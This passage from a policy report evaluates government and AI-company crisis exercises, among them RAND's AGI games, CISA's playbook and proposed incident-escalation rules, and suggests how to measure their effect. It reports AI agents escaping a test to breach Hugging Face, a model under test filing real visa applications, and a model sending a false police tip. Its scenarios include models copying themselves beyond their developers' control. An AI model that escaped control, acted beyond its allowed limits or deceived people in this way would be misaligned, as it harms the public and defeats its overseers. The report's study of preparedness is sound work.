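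Officials change jobs, which limits what involvement in a scenario can achieve. By the time covid arrived, both the prime minister and the health secretary of October 2016 had left those posts. Any change an exercise makes to an official's beliefs leaves with her, and her successor inherits only what she wrote down, assigned and funded. Someone who helped to write a scenario may push harder to fix the weaknesses it exposes, but only while she is in the post.

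Because the exercises were kept secret, outside organisations that might have pressed for changes could not do so. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, learned of Exercise Alice only in 2022, through the Inquiry. Its chief executive said that knowing how important quarantine might be would have changed local planning. Private care homes and the Royal College of Nursing could not learn from Cygnus either, though the exercise had shown that hospitals would need to move patients into social care.

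The Inquiry wants governments to publish a report within three months of every civil emergency exercise, unless national security prevents it, and, within six months, an action plan saying which body will do what. These documents would go into a single archive. Nobody has tested whether publication gets more lessons carried out, and officials may design easier exercises if they expect their failures to be published. To reduce that risk, the Inquiry recommends that outside experts challenge the planning of pandemic exercises. Even if publication had no effect on officials, people could count how many lessons from each exercise a government had carried out, without waiting for a public inquiry to obtain the figures.

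## What AI crisis exercises have been run and what they show

Nobody has checked whether the lessons of AI crisis exercises were acted on, as the Covid inquiry did for Exercise Cygnus. Most of the exercises with officials date from 2024 or later. Organisers have published much about what players said they would need in a crisis, but very little about whether anyone then provided it.

### RAND's "Day After" games

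RAND, where formal scenarios began, now runs what is probably the largest series of AI crisis games. Ten to 16 people play the president's most senior security advisers, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs them on a crisis and they discuss what to recommend. The expert then tells them how the crisis has developed, usually for the worse, and they discuss it again. A game takes two hours and the players don't have to prepare. Rich Girven, one of the researchers behind the series, counted 52 games by late 2025, covering nine scenarios and taking more than 1,400 hours of players' time. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of games in the hundreds.

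Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person, though researchers dispute the definition. RAND staff write the scenarios, and the second turn is based on what the players recommended in the first. This report calls these tabletop exercises and counts the participants as players, not builders.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four games that RAND ran over two months starting in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later in the scenario, the players learn that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) launched the attack. Nobody controls the agents, which have spread around the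 world and begun taking over factories.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to deter China from moving against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted China to join a coalition against the terrorists. If an AI agent had escaped human control, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. A government can hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time, so the players wanted a much faster way to trace an attack. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. The village grain stores in the farming plan were the same kind of measure.

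Smith and colleagues report much of this as what "participants" wanted, so it matters who the participants were.

| Players | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former top officials | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

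Two-thirds of the players were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. In the third game, 11 of the 12 players were analysts, most of them junior. Only the fourth game, where everyone had worked in government, closely resembled the meeting it simulated. Smith and colleagues found that players in all four games wanted a private channel to Beijing, but this partly reflects what think tanks already recommend. It would help to know whether players in the fourth game wanted anything that those in the third did not.

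In RAND's games, a notetaker wrote down the discussion, and analysts later went through the notes to pick out the main issues and the capabilities that players lacked. They included needs that the discussion only implied, so some of the list is the analysts' interpretation. Smith and colleagues describe no survey of the players beforehand and no contact with them months later. The facilitator did ask players to look back at their first decisions, but only at the end of each two-hour game.

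RAND planned to run the scenario again with some of the missing capabilities added, such as the ability to trace the attack quickly. That is a good way to test whether a recommendation would help within the game, but it cannot show whether any agency has acted on it.

Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, report on ten games with 119 participants, including senior officials and subject experts. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus made with the help of AI, a pandemic follows, and governments and armed groups race to get similar weapons. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. That priority was hardly new to biodefence officials, since American exercises had been exposing problems with sharing outbreak information for a decade. Like the MIT players of the 1960s, the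 players in these games seem mainly to have become more aware of things they already knew.

In the more useful part, players had to judge whether AI gives attackers a wholly new ability or only helps people who could have made a weapon anyway. They also had to choose between restricting AI models and going after the people most likely to misuse them. Answering those questions takes laboratory evidence and intelligence, so a dozen people cannot settle them in an afternoon. But an official who has argued about them for two hours may know better what to ask her own scientists.

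In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report running a third scenario six times. In it, China launches a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months, and then an American company says it has already reached AGI and asks the government for support. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or slow China's. Those who worried most about the danger to humanity were more willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. Most players presumably had these worries before the game.

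### Three governments and a national champion

Shamir and colleagues describe the European sessions of 2026, which used the same method with a better choice of players. Between 45 and 60 senior officials took part, in one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed the exercise with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and Mila, a research institute in Montreal. They based it on that year's *International AI Safety Report*.

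In the first turn, criminals are using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government has publicly backed and funded the model's developer. That gives the cabinet some power over the company, but using it would mean admitting a failure and damaging a firm that the country regards as a strategic asset. The ministers also can't reliably assess the model themselves, so they depend on what the developer chooses to tell them.

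In the second turn, a competitor released an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. It was as capable as FlowGPT and had few safeguards. Whatever the cabinet forced FlowGPT's developer to do, the criminals would switch to the new model. The officials had to consider how to protect vulnerable systems and whether to share intelligence only with close allies or also with possible adversaries.

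The officials came away wanting, among other things, regular reviews of cyberdefences, their own experts to evaluate AI models, and international arrangements that can start working quickly. Some of these wishes follow directly from the script. For example, the players wanted independent assessment after the designers had decided that nobody could assess FlowGPT independently. An exercise like this can make officials feel how bad it would be to lack their own experts, but it does not show how much Germany or France lacks them. The infection rate in Dark Winter had a similar effect on its players.

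One finding depends less on the script. The officials spent much of their time debating whether they faced a national crisis or an ordinary cyber problem, instead of responding to it. They concluded that governments should agree in advance on when an AI incident becomes a national crisis. This is also the easiest recommendation to check, because a threshold takes up only a paragraph or two in a national plan, and an outsider with access to the plan could look for it. RAND published the findings on 1 July 2026, so it would be unfair to blame the three governments if they haven't added a threshold yet.

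### From two exercises to a playbook

The clearest case of an AI exercise leading to an official document comes from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which held two tabletop exercises in 2024. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, more than 50 people attended the first, a four-hour exercise in June at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. They came from the US and other governments and from companies including Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir. CISA wanted to know how companies and governments should share information when a cyberattack involves an AI system.

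According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the agency ran the exercises to gather lessons for a playbook on handling AI security incidents. It used the second exercise to test a draft with AI companies and with infrastructure operators that were adopting AI. It published the finished playbook, a guide to sharing information voluntarily, in January 2025.

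The people who would have to use CISA's playbook tried out a draft before it was final, which is better than a list of things that players wished they had. They partly built the plan, even if they were only players in the scenario. But it is hard to tell what the exercises contributed. CISA had already decided to write a playbook when it held the first exercise, so the exercise cannot be why the playbook exists. CISA does not say in its account which procedures it added or changed as a result. Comparing the draft that players tested with the published version would answer part of the question, though companies might have made many of the same comments if CISA had emailed them the draft.

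Clayton Romans, who helped run the programme at CISA, told Axios that the first exercise had also shown the agency whom to contact at each company, and the companies whom to contact in government. This is plausible, and Manchester's hospital staff and the farmers in Koutiala described the same benefit. But it does not last, because people leave their posts. If a fifth of staff leave each year, as in the earlier example, the chance that two people who met in Reston were both still in post in late July 2026 was about 39 per cent. A playbook that lists roles instead of names would stay useful for longer.

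### Games about the race to build AI

Intelligence Rising is a game about competition rather than an emergency. Players represent the American and Chinese governments and AI companies, each trying to develop more powerful systems. Its organisers call it a tabletop exercise, but it is closer to a wargame because the players act against one another. The organisers have drawn lessons from 43 games, which took almost 200 hours in total. Players often reached international agreements on AI but then had trouble making them hold. Cybersecurity was critical, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

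These lessons come from the facilitators' reflections on games they ran themselves. They are useful for designing other games. A pattern that recurs across 43 games probably isn't due to one group of players, but it could be due to the rules, which the groups shared.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts the development of AI, uses games to improve a written scenario. Its *AI 2027* describes a rapid advance in AI, with two different endings, and draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The group wrote one period at a time until it reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. An official who only reads the scenario is reading something that many players helped to shape. If it persuades her, that supports using exercises to produce a better document, which is one of the two ways that joint work might have helped Bonargent's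 partnerships.

The project's later games show how much the outcome depends on the designers' assumptions. Someone who played two of them found that humans won easily when the American government was unusually alarmed and competent and arranged a long pause in AI development. When China was the alarmed and competent government, the AIs won easily. Each game was run only once, and the player thought that China simply had less leverage than the United States.

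The exercise that came closest to having officials build AI scenarios took place in Canada. In spring 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, hosted a full-day session that led to *AI National Security Scenarios*. People from government, universities and business took part, and staff from the government's foresight unit led two of the groups. As in Bonargent's best cases, a central government office was a partner from the start. A later comparison of Canadian plans with these scenarios would be useful.

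None of the organisers seems to have published a study that asked players or builders months later what they had done differently. RAND has the best opportunity to do so, since it has run the same short game with hundreds of people. We would learn more about the effect of these games from interviewing even a dozen officials who took part in 2025 than from running another dozen games.

### The breach of July 2026

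In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. On 30 July, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter to President Trump that called the event foreseeable. The signatories wrote, "We could not have asked for a clearer warning shot."

People had foreseen something like it. RAND's players had dealt with runaway agents more than a year earlier, and so had the participants in an April 2025 simulation in Washington. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes how they played American agencies and foreign governments responding to ambiguous signs that a leading AI laboratory had lost control of a system. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of it.

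In RAND's scenario, the players spent their first turn arguing over who was behind the attack, and their most urgent request was for a faster way to find out. In the real breach, the letter to the president could identify the culprit, a model that had escaped from a test, within about a week. Tracing may well be harder next time, but a government that had prepared only for the problem in the exercise would have prepared for the wrong problem in this case.

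It isn't clear whether any exercise helped anyone respond to the breach. To find out, an investigator would have to ask the people who handled it whether they opened CISA's playbook, called someone they knew from an exercise, or recognised the situation from a game. The most convincing evidence about the Manchester exercises came from asking health workers similar questions. The interviews should happen soon, before later events change what people remember.

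Another case in 2026 involved South Korean financial companies, including two banks that reported breaches. The security firm CrowdStrike believes a hacker from China stole the data of tens of thousands of customers using AI tools, some of them built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), an article about crisis rehearsals, describes the thefts but does not report that anyone had rehearsed a response to them.

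Real incidents also make exercises harder to evaluate. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 22 July 2026) reports that in July 2026 members of the US House of Representatives played through a crisis over Taiwan that included AI-enabled Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure. About a week later, members of Congress were reading about the Hugging Face incident. If the House members who played now vote for more spending on cyberdefence, either the game or the news may have persuaded them.

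### What the companies rehearse

Curi reported on 9 October 2026 that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe. They expected a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water, and they were preparing for the public and political revolt that would follow. Many people in the industry told her they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

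An OpenAI spokesperson said the company runs "preparedness exercises" on a range of scenarios that are "not treated as inevitable", but did not confirm or deny that a public revolt is one of them. Anthropic declined to comment.

These rehearsals are unusual because participants can act on what they learn. An executive who decides that her company needs a faster way to shut down its systems doesn't have to persuade a president or wait for a budget. If the organisers' belief about participation holds anywhere, it should hold here. But the companies have published no scenario, list of players or after-action report, so outsiders can't check what they rehearsed or changed.

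Curi reports that the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress as fast as possible, which is not the result most exercise organisers have in mind. Executives think regulation has no chance of passing now, and they want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster. Their planners assume that Democrats would try to shut AI down quickly but would run into difficulties, such as an economy that now depends heavily on building data centres and the many open-weight models already in circulation.

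A company is entitled to prepare for its critics, and members of Congress who know more about AI may write better laws. The companies may also be rehearsing how to contain a runaway system, which would be less newsworthy. Still, an exercise that led a company to hire lobbyists would meet every test of uptake in this report, even if it made no one safer.

RAND researchers Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), in *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, drew on five tabletop exercises, interviews and earlier research to suggest what businesses could do under existing law. They recommend that AI developers have separate staff for managing AI risk, set up formal routes for raising an alarm, and write down their arguments that a system is safe. Companies that only use AI could start with a named executive and a list of where they use it. An outsider could check whether companies had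 adopted many of these measures, but because the advice also draws on interviews and earlier research, it would be hard to tell what the exercises added.

### Should developers write the scenarios?

A realistic AI scenario needs knowledge that only developers have, such as how a model behaved in testing, how quickly they could switch it off, and which safeguards have failed before. In the RAND games, many players pointed out that most AI expertise is in private companies, so the government might need to partner with them to analyse an attack. The European officials had to rely on the developer's account of its own model. In the Two Moonshots games, players had to judge whether a company had really built AGI while that company was asking the government for help.

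Developers also have a lot to gain or lose from the choice of scenario. Suppose that a company helps to write one for a cabinet exercise. If criminals use a rival's open-weight model to attack hospitals, the obvious remedies are to restrict open-weight models and buy better defences, perhaps from the company itself. If the company's own model escapes during internal testing, the obvious remedy is to stop training more powerful ones. Both scenarios could be accurate in every technical detail, so independent experts who checked the draft for mistakes would not find the bias in the choice between them. The engineer who helps to write a city's flood scenarios has the same conflict of interest, and military wargamers worry about their sponsors for similar reasons.

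There is no public evidence that a developer has skewed an AI exercise in this way. Microsoft hosted CISA's first exercise and several AI companies took part, which gave them a chance to influence the playbook, but this doesn't show that they misused it. RAND paid for the Robot Insurgency games with its own income and gifts, some of them from philanthropies that worry about catastrophic risks from AI. It says donors have no influence over its findings. If its funders did have an effect, they would probably make scenarios more alarming, whereas a developer would more likely want scenarios to be reassuring about its own products.

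In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) proposes a way to use developers' knowledge without letting them choose the scenarios. A public authority would keep a library of crisis scenarios, selected by an independent technical panel with rotating members. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for every scenario that concerned them, setting out what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. Organisations with good plans might get easier access to government contracts, and those that failed to act when their own trigger came could lose a deposit.

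Mengesha thinks that companies will not do this voluntarily, because vague commitments leave them room to bargain with regulators and competitors, which clear triggers would take away. Preparedness also benefits everyone, while the company that slows down or keeps spare capacity bears the cost. Existing company policies contain triggers, but mostly for what a company's own model can do. Mengesha lists cases that these policies handle badly, including a model that copies itself out of the company's control but cannot improve itself. A panel would have reason to include such a case, which a developer might prefer to leave out.

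The scheme has weaknesses. Most people who know enough to sit on the panel have worked for a developer or may want to, and a panel without access to the newest models would write scenarios about last year's models. A company could also file a trigger so extreme that it would almost never have to act. Publishing the plans side by side would expose the worst of these triggers, but Mengesha expects some filings to stay restricted. Nobody has tried the registry, and creating it with real penalties would probably take the kind of law that executives, according to Curi, think cannot pass. Mengesha suggests that disclosure alone might improve coordination a good deal, and a government could start by asking each developer to answer the same three or four scenarios in writing.

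## How an AI crisis exercise could change conduct and show that it did

Governments and AI companies could improve their exercises next year without the new law that Mengesha's registry would probably need. Most of the useful changes are to what happens before and after the game. The evidence for these changes is uneven, and for some of the most sensible ones it consists only of old failures.

### Who comes, and what they write

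Those with the authority to approve the result should attend, at least while the group decides what to do. President Johnson did not take part in the Sigma games. Downes-Martin and colleagues tell organisers to "recruit, not invite" senior leaders and to have them lead teams. The support for this advice is modest, since it rests on practitioners' judgement and a few historical cases. The advice is consistent with the experience of the American cities that tested letters, where staff had wanted decision makers to make the work a priority.

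Each leader should also bring someone who expects to be in the same job two years later, because leaders move on, as they did after Exercise Cygnus. At an AI laboratory, the pair might be the executive who can halt a training run and the engineer who would see the first alert. Leaders are known to change jobs often, but it is a guess that a permanent official will preserve the lessons.

An Australian trial had a simple way of recruiting both kinds of people. *Increasing the capacity of policy agencies to use research findings* (Williamson, Barker and colleagues, 2019) describes the trial, which involved six health policy agencies in Sydney. According to *Policymakers’ experience of a capacity-building intervention*, each chief executive signed an agreement to take part and named a member of staff to coordinate the work. Organisers of a crisis exercise could ask for the same, which would give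 them someone to telephone nine months later.

Participants should supply the facts about their own organisation, such as who is on call at night and who has to approve a shutdown. *Building Resilience in Immature Organisations Against Cyber Crises Through Immersive Training* (2026) lists a mismatch between the scenario and the participants' real organisation as one cause of distorted behaviour in cyber exercises. Unfamiliar software and unclear rules also distort behaviour, so the trainers gave participants time to explore the simulated systems before the crisis began. The paper also warns against adding detail just for realism, because participants waste time investigating it.

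Independent authors should decide what goes wrong, how the AI system behaves and what each countermeasure achieves. A developer's engineers can correct technical mistakes, but the developer has too much at stake to decide what goes wrong. Fixed assumptions also save time. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (2026), an account of a pilot workshop on governing complex AI systems, credits defined roles and constraints with reducing unproductive "what if" debates. Both lessons come from people's accounts of their own events, with no comparison group.

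That leaves the leaders with little to write, but a little may be enough. In the forecasting experiments, people accepted a model far more readily when they could adjust its answers slightly. It is best to let leaders change the response plan, since they will have to carry it out and will defend it later. Attachment to a plan they have just tried on somebody else's scenario does less harm than pride in a scenario of their own that leaves out the worst danger. Nobody has tested this division of labour.

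### The plan, the calendar and the list of jobs

An exercise should end in a change to a document that the organisation already uses. This choice has the strongest quantitative evidence. American cities adopted 27 per cent of tested messages, and most of those were changes to messages they already sent. Crisis plans differ from these messages, but a plan with an editor and a yearly review has the same advantage.

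An American AI company could use one crisis exercise to write its criteria for AI incidents and to hold a drill, both of which it would have to do anyway if it followed recent federal guidance. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is voluntary guidance from the US standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA). It recommends that companies run drills and set criteria and severity scores for "control incidents" and near-misses, but leaves the scores themselves to future work. In a control incident, an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident.

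Evidence on timing from research partnerships favours the period after an election over the two years before one. That points to early 2027 for an American exercise, since the midterm elections were in November 2026. The finding comes from poorer countries and part of it could be chance, so a budget deadline should count for more. Downes-Martin's group wants the exercise's report to arrive in time for the sponsor's decision. A department that submits its budget in September could hold the exercise in May, which leaves time to work out what a remedy would cost. For a laboratory, the equivalent deadline is the start of a large training run, because postponing a run is cheaper than stopping one.

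Before anyone leaves, the group should pick no more than three actions, and the senior person should give each one an owner, a date and a budget. If there is no money for an action, she should say so and remove it. A refusal is better than an unfunded action that falsely reassures a future health secretary. These steps are a response to Exercise Alice, where nobody was responsible for the 12 actions. But Alice doesn't prove that such steps would have prevented the failure, and the researchers who got American health departments to choose three actions never checked what happened to them.

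### When does an AI incident become a national crisis?

The officials in the European sessions of 2026 wanted this question answered before the next crisis, and it is a good test of the whole approach. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, notes that California, New York and the EU require companies to report AI incidents, but that no American federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

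The United States has a six-level scale for cyberattacks. Matthews, in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, describes the levels, which run from white, for an unconfirmed or insignificant incident, to black, for an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the government's stability or American lives. The scale would work for an AI-assisted attack on a power grid. It would work less well for an AI agent that had escaped but not yet hurt anyone, because officials rank incidents by their likely consequences and would have little idea what those were.

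Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and applied them to ten incidents. They found two gaps in existing law. First, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI models, mostly require harm before a company has to report. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) is reportable only if death, injury or property damage follows. Second, California assesses each incident separately. One of its thresholds is death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage, so a hundred small breaches with the same cause could all fall below it.

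Gomez and colleagues borrowed remedies from other fields. International health rules require governments to report even a single case of smallpox. The EU's rules for financial firms, known as DORA, require banks to add up incidents that share a cause.

Suppose that a national crisis unit uses these ideas to draft a rule. A duty officer must call a crisis meeting within two hours if

- a developer cannot confirm that it has stopped an agent that broke its limits, or a powerful model has been copied outside its control, even if nobody has suffered harm;
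- three incidents with the same cause hit at least two essential services within 30 days; or
- one AI-related incident has cut off an essential service to more than 100,000 people for 24 hours.

The figures of 100,000 and 24 hours come from DORA, and the others are invented. Participants get the draft a week ahead and correct the details. At the exercise, small groups apply the draft to several cases, knowing only what a duty officer would have known, and write down their answers before they talk.

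| Case | Result under the draft | What the groups want |
|---|---|---|
| An agent submits 20 incomplete visa applications to a live government site. The developer has stopped it | No meeting | No meeting |
| An agent breaks into another company, and the developer cannot rule out surviving copies | Meeting | Meeting |
| Criminals use one open-weight model against two hospitals and a water company in three weeks | Meeting | Meeting |
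| Two million people have had no access to their bank accounts for 20 hours | No meeting | Meeting |
| Someone copies a small, outdated model from a developer's servers | Unclear | No meeting |

The visa case is real. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model under test could not load a practice form, found the real one on a State Department website and filed applications there. None of them went through.

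The last two cases expose mistakes in the draft. No sensible officer would wait another four hours for the bank, so the groups add "or will probably last 24 hours". They also have to define "powerful". A committee might have caught both problems on paper, which is how Gomez and colleagues did their own testing. But they admit that other assessors might have judged the cases differently, and suggest tabletop exercises with several kinds of participant as a check. A sentence needs rewriting if three groups of officials read it and give different answers.

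The two hours also start only when somebody notices, and no wording can solve that problem. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. According to Hoefer, the company detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The rule therefore needs a companion page for developers specifying how often they check their logs and whom they call.

The alarm's sensitivity should depend on the costs of a needless meeting and a late response. If a needless meeting wastes £10,000 of officials' time and a late start in a real crisis costs £10 million, a meeting is worth calling even if only one alarm in a thousand is real. In practice, officials would start sending their deputies after far fewer false alarms than that, so the rule only summons a meeting, and the people there decide whether there is a crisis.

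The remaining work is dull, and it is where the lessons of Cygnus got lost.

| Deadline | Who | What | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before people leave | Head of the crisis unit | Takes the job and names a successor in case she moves | Signed action sheet |
| Day 14 | Her deputy | Sends the corrected rule to ministries and developers | Dated draft |
| Day 45 | Government lawyer | Settles which company information officials may share | Written advice |
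| Day 90 | Minister | Signs the procedure and funds the night rota | Signed text and budget line |
| Day 180 | Audit office | Rings the duty officer one night, unannounced, with an invented case | Log of the time taken |

The minister's signature counts as uptake, and the officer's answer to the night-time call counts as follow-through. The call matters because a signature shows little about what people will do. Kathy Hsu makes a similar point about cyber defence in FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* (2026), writing that a completed assessment cannot establish whether defences and response procedures will work together. She wants agencies and infrastructure companies to use shared criteria for their exercises, which would also let an investigator compare the exercises.

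### A trial with three groups

Even a perfect record of signatures would not show that the exercise caused them, since a ministry might have written a threshold after the July 2026 breach anyway. To find out, an investigator could recruit willing agencies and draw lots to decide which ones do the exercise.

Agencies in the reading group would receive a good report on a pilot exercise, including the draft rule, and a short briefing for the person in charge. The playing group would get the same report and a two-hour exercise on a scenario that others wrote. The building group would help write the local details and the response rule, and then play. All three groups would fill in the same action sheet, so that the sheet itself couldn't cause differences between them. Players would also need a background workshop as long as the builders' writing session, so that the two groups would differ only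 in whether they helped build the exercise.

The investigators should fix the list of decisions that count before agencies are randomly assigned to groups, and the people who check the documents should not know which group each agency was in. They would look for a named owner and a dated draft after three months, and a signed threshold after 12 months. Williamson and colleagues found that policy documents can take more than a year to develop, so a one-page rule is a better choice than a national strategy, and a count after two years would be worth paying for.

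The closest precedent is the Canadian trial of tailored messages and knowledge brokers, which Dobbins, Hanna and colleagues (2009) report in *A randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of knowledge translation and exchange*. Its results suggest that self-ratings are a poor measure of change. Health departments rated their own use of research higher at the end in all three groups, including the one that had only a website, and the ratings did not distinguish the groups. A difference appeared only when the researchers counted how many of 11 recommended policies and programmes each department was running. Departments that got messages gained 1.67 more than those with only the website. But they had started about one programme behind, so they finished only about two-thirds of a programme ahead, and some of the gain may have been catching up. Researchers running a crisis trial should record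 what each agency already has in place and balance the groups so that they start at similar levels.

Williamson and colleagues also cite an earlier randomised study of whether policymakers used a report more if they had helped produce it, which is nearly the same question as this report's. Nduku's team found no trial of co-production in their review, so they must have left this study out or classed it differently.

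### How many agencies?

Suppose that 10 per cent of the agencies that read the report act within a year, and the investigators want to be able to detect a rise to 30 per cent among those that play. They accept a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80 per cent chance of finding a real one (the power). These choices give the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula. The number of agencies in each group is

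(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.70) / (0.30 − 0.10)² = 7.84 × 0.30 / 0.04 = 58.8,

or 59 agencies, which makes 177 for three groups. The 0.30 measures how much the results would scatter by chance. The gap between the groups is squared, so a smaller gap soon becomes expensive to detect.

| Rise to detect | Agencies per group (about) |
|---|---|
| From 10% to 30% | 59 |
| From 10% to 24% (the same effect, if three in ten agencies don't turn up) | 109 |
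| From 10% to 20% | 196 |
| From 20% to 30% (for instance, builders against players) | 290 |

The row for absent agencies is realistic, since about 15 per cent of the Canadian departments offered a knowledge broker did not engage at all, and about as many engaged only to a limited extent. The investigators have to count such agencies in the group they were assigned to, because leaving them out would bring back the selection effect that the lottery removed.

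A rise of 20 points is also optimistic, since it is about the upper bound that Bonargent put on the effect of research partnerships. *The effectiveness of knowledge translation strategies used in public health*, a systematic review, found differences in changed practice in only one of five randomised trials, the Canadian study. A trial with 59 agencies per group could show that an exercise is much better than a report. It would probably not show whether building is better than playing, which is the organisers' central belief, unless building had a very large effect. If money is short, it makes sense to drop a group and answer one question properly.

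Inviting more officials from each agency would not enlarge the sample, because each agency makes a single decision to sign a threshold or not. Ten officials from each of 59 agencies would still produce only 59 decisions. With six agencies per group and ten officials from each, an investigator would have six cases per group, not 60, and one new minister could change the result. Extra officials may still make the exercise work better, since more people would go home wanting the rule.

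Adding more officials from the same agency helps a little if the trial measures opinions, but colleagues tend to think alike. If the correlation between two colleagues' answers is 0.2, ten officials from one agency provide as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 3.6, unconnected people. A hundred officials would provide as much as about 4.8.

No country has 177 national crisis units, and only a handful of companies train the most capable models. A full trial would have to use states, cities, regulators, hospitals and power companies. The Brazilian experiment with mayors shows that such samples exist, but applying the result to a cabinet would require judging how much ministers resemble mayors.

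### When a full trial is out of reach

With fewer agencies, organisers can use a waiting list. They draw lots to decide who plays now and who plays in a year, and compare the two halves in the meantime. Every agency eventually gets to play, and news of another breach would reach both halves at once. The main weakness is that waiting agencies may put off writing a threshold until their turn comes, which would make the exercise look more effective than it is.

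The Sydney trial used a version of this. Two agencies, chosen by lot, started in each of three six-month periods, and the researchers measured all six every six months. Staff became more confident in their research skills, and leaders reported better systems. Eighteen of the 20 measures changed in the hoped-for direction, though many of the changes could have been due to chance. All 20 measures came from the same six agencies, so the 18 favorable results are weaker evidence than 18 independent ones would be.

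Beliefs are much easier to study than conduct, because investigators can assign individual officials to read or to play. World Climate players' sense of urgency rose by 0.38 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of that size between players and readers would take about 109 people per group (2 × 7.84 / 0.38²), and somewhat more because players in one room influence each other. RAND has had far more players than that. Such a study could also survey everyone again after six months, but it would not show what their agencies did.

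For the few leading laboratories, the lottery could choose weaknesses instead of companies. Six companies, for example, could each list ten of their own weaknesses. An outsider would draw five at random from each list for the exercise, and a year later an auditor would count how many of the 30 rehearsed weaknesses and how many of the other 30 the companies had fixed. Each company would serve as its own comparison. The result would overstate the benefit if companies fixed the rehearsed weaknesses with money they would otherwise have spent on the others.

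The cheapest option is to write predictions down. A week before the exercise, the agency lists what it intends to do in the coming year anyway, and a few outsiders estimate the probability of each possible step. If the agency then formally adopts a threshold that all the outsiders had given a 10 per cent chance, it is reasonable to attribute the decision partly to the exercise. The method is weak because events in the news might have prompted the decision instead, and forecasters can be badly wrong, as they were about the American cities.

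### Secrecy and reluctance

CISA did not disclose what incident its players faced in June 2024, and Axios described this as standard practice for tabletop exercises. There are good reasons for this secrecy, but an agency could keep the scenario secret and still publish how many actions it agreed to take and how many it had completed after three and 12 months. It could let an auditor with security clearance see the rest.

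Companies have a harder problem because their records can be used against them in court. Hoefer points out that a candid incident report is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer, because it sets out what a company knew and when. If a laboratory's action sheet lists a weakness and its owner, and the laboratory then misses the deadline, the sheet also becomes evidence against it, so its lawyers will prefer vaguer wording. Legislators could keep exercise records out of lawsuits, though that would also protect a company that rehearsed a failure and then ignored it. Exercise designers writing for DomPrep recommend promising participants that nobody will be blamed or quoted by name. That should make people franker, and it is compatible with naming owners if the promise covers what people say and not the tasks they accept.

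Some agencies will refuse to be studied. In Canada, 108 of 141 health departments agreed to join a trial, and those that declined were mostly reorganising, tired of research projects or busy with other priorities. Refusals limit whom the result applies to, but they don't bias the comparison if investigators randomly assign agencies to groups after they agree to join. Only 88 of the 108 departments answered the final survey. With the same rates of refusal and nonresponse, a crisis trial would have to invite about 286 agencies and start with 73 per group to end up with 59 per group. Investigators who count signed documents instead of sending surveys should lose fewer.

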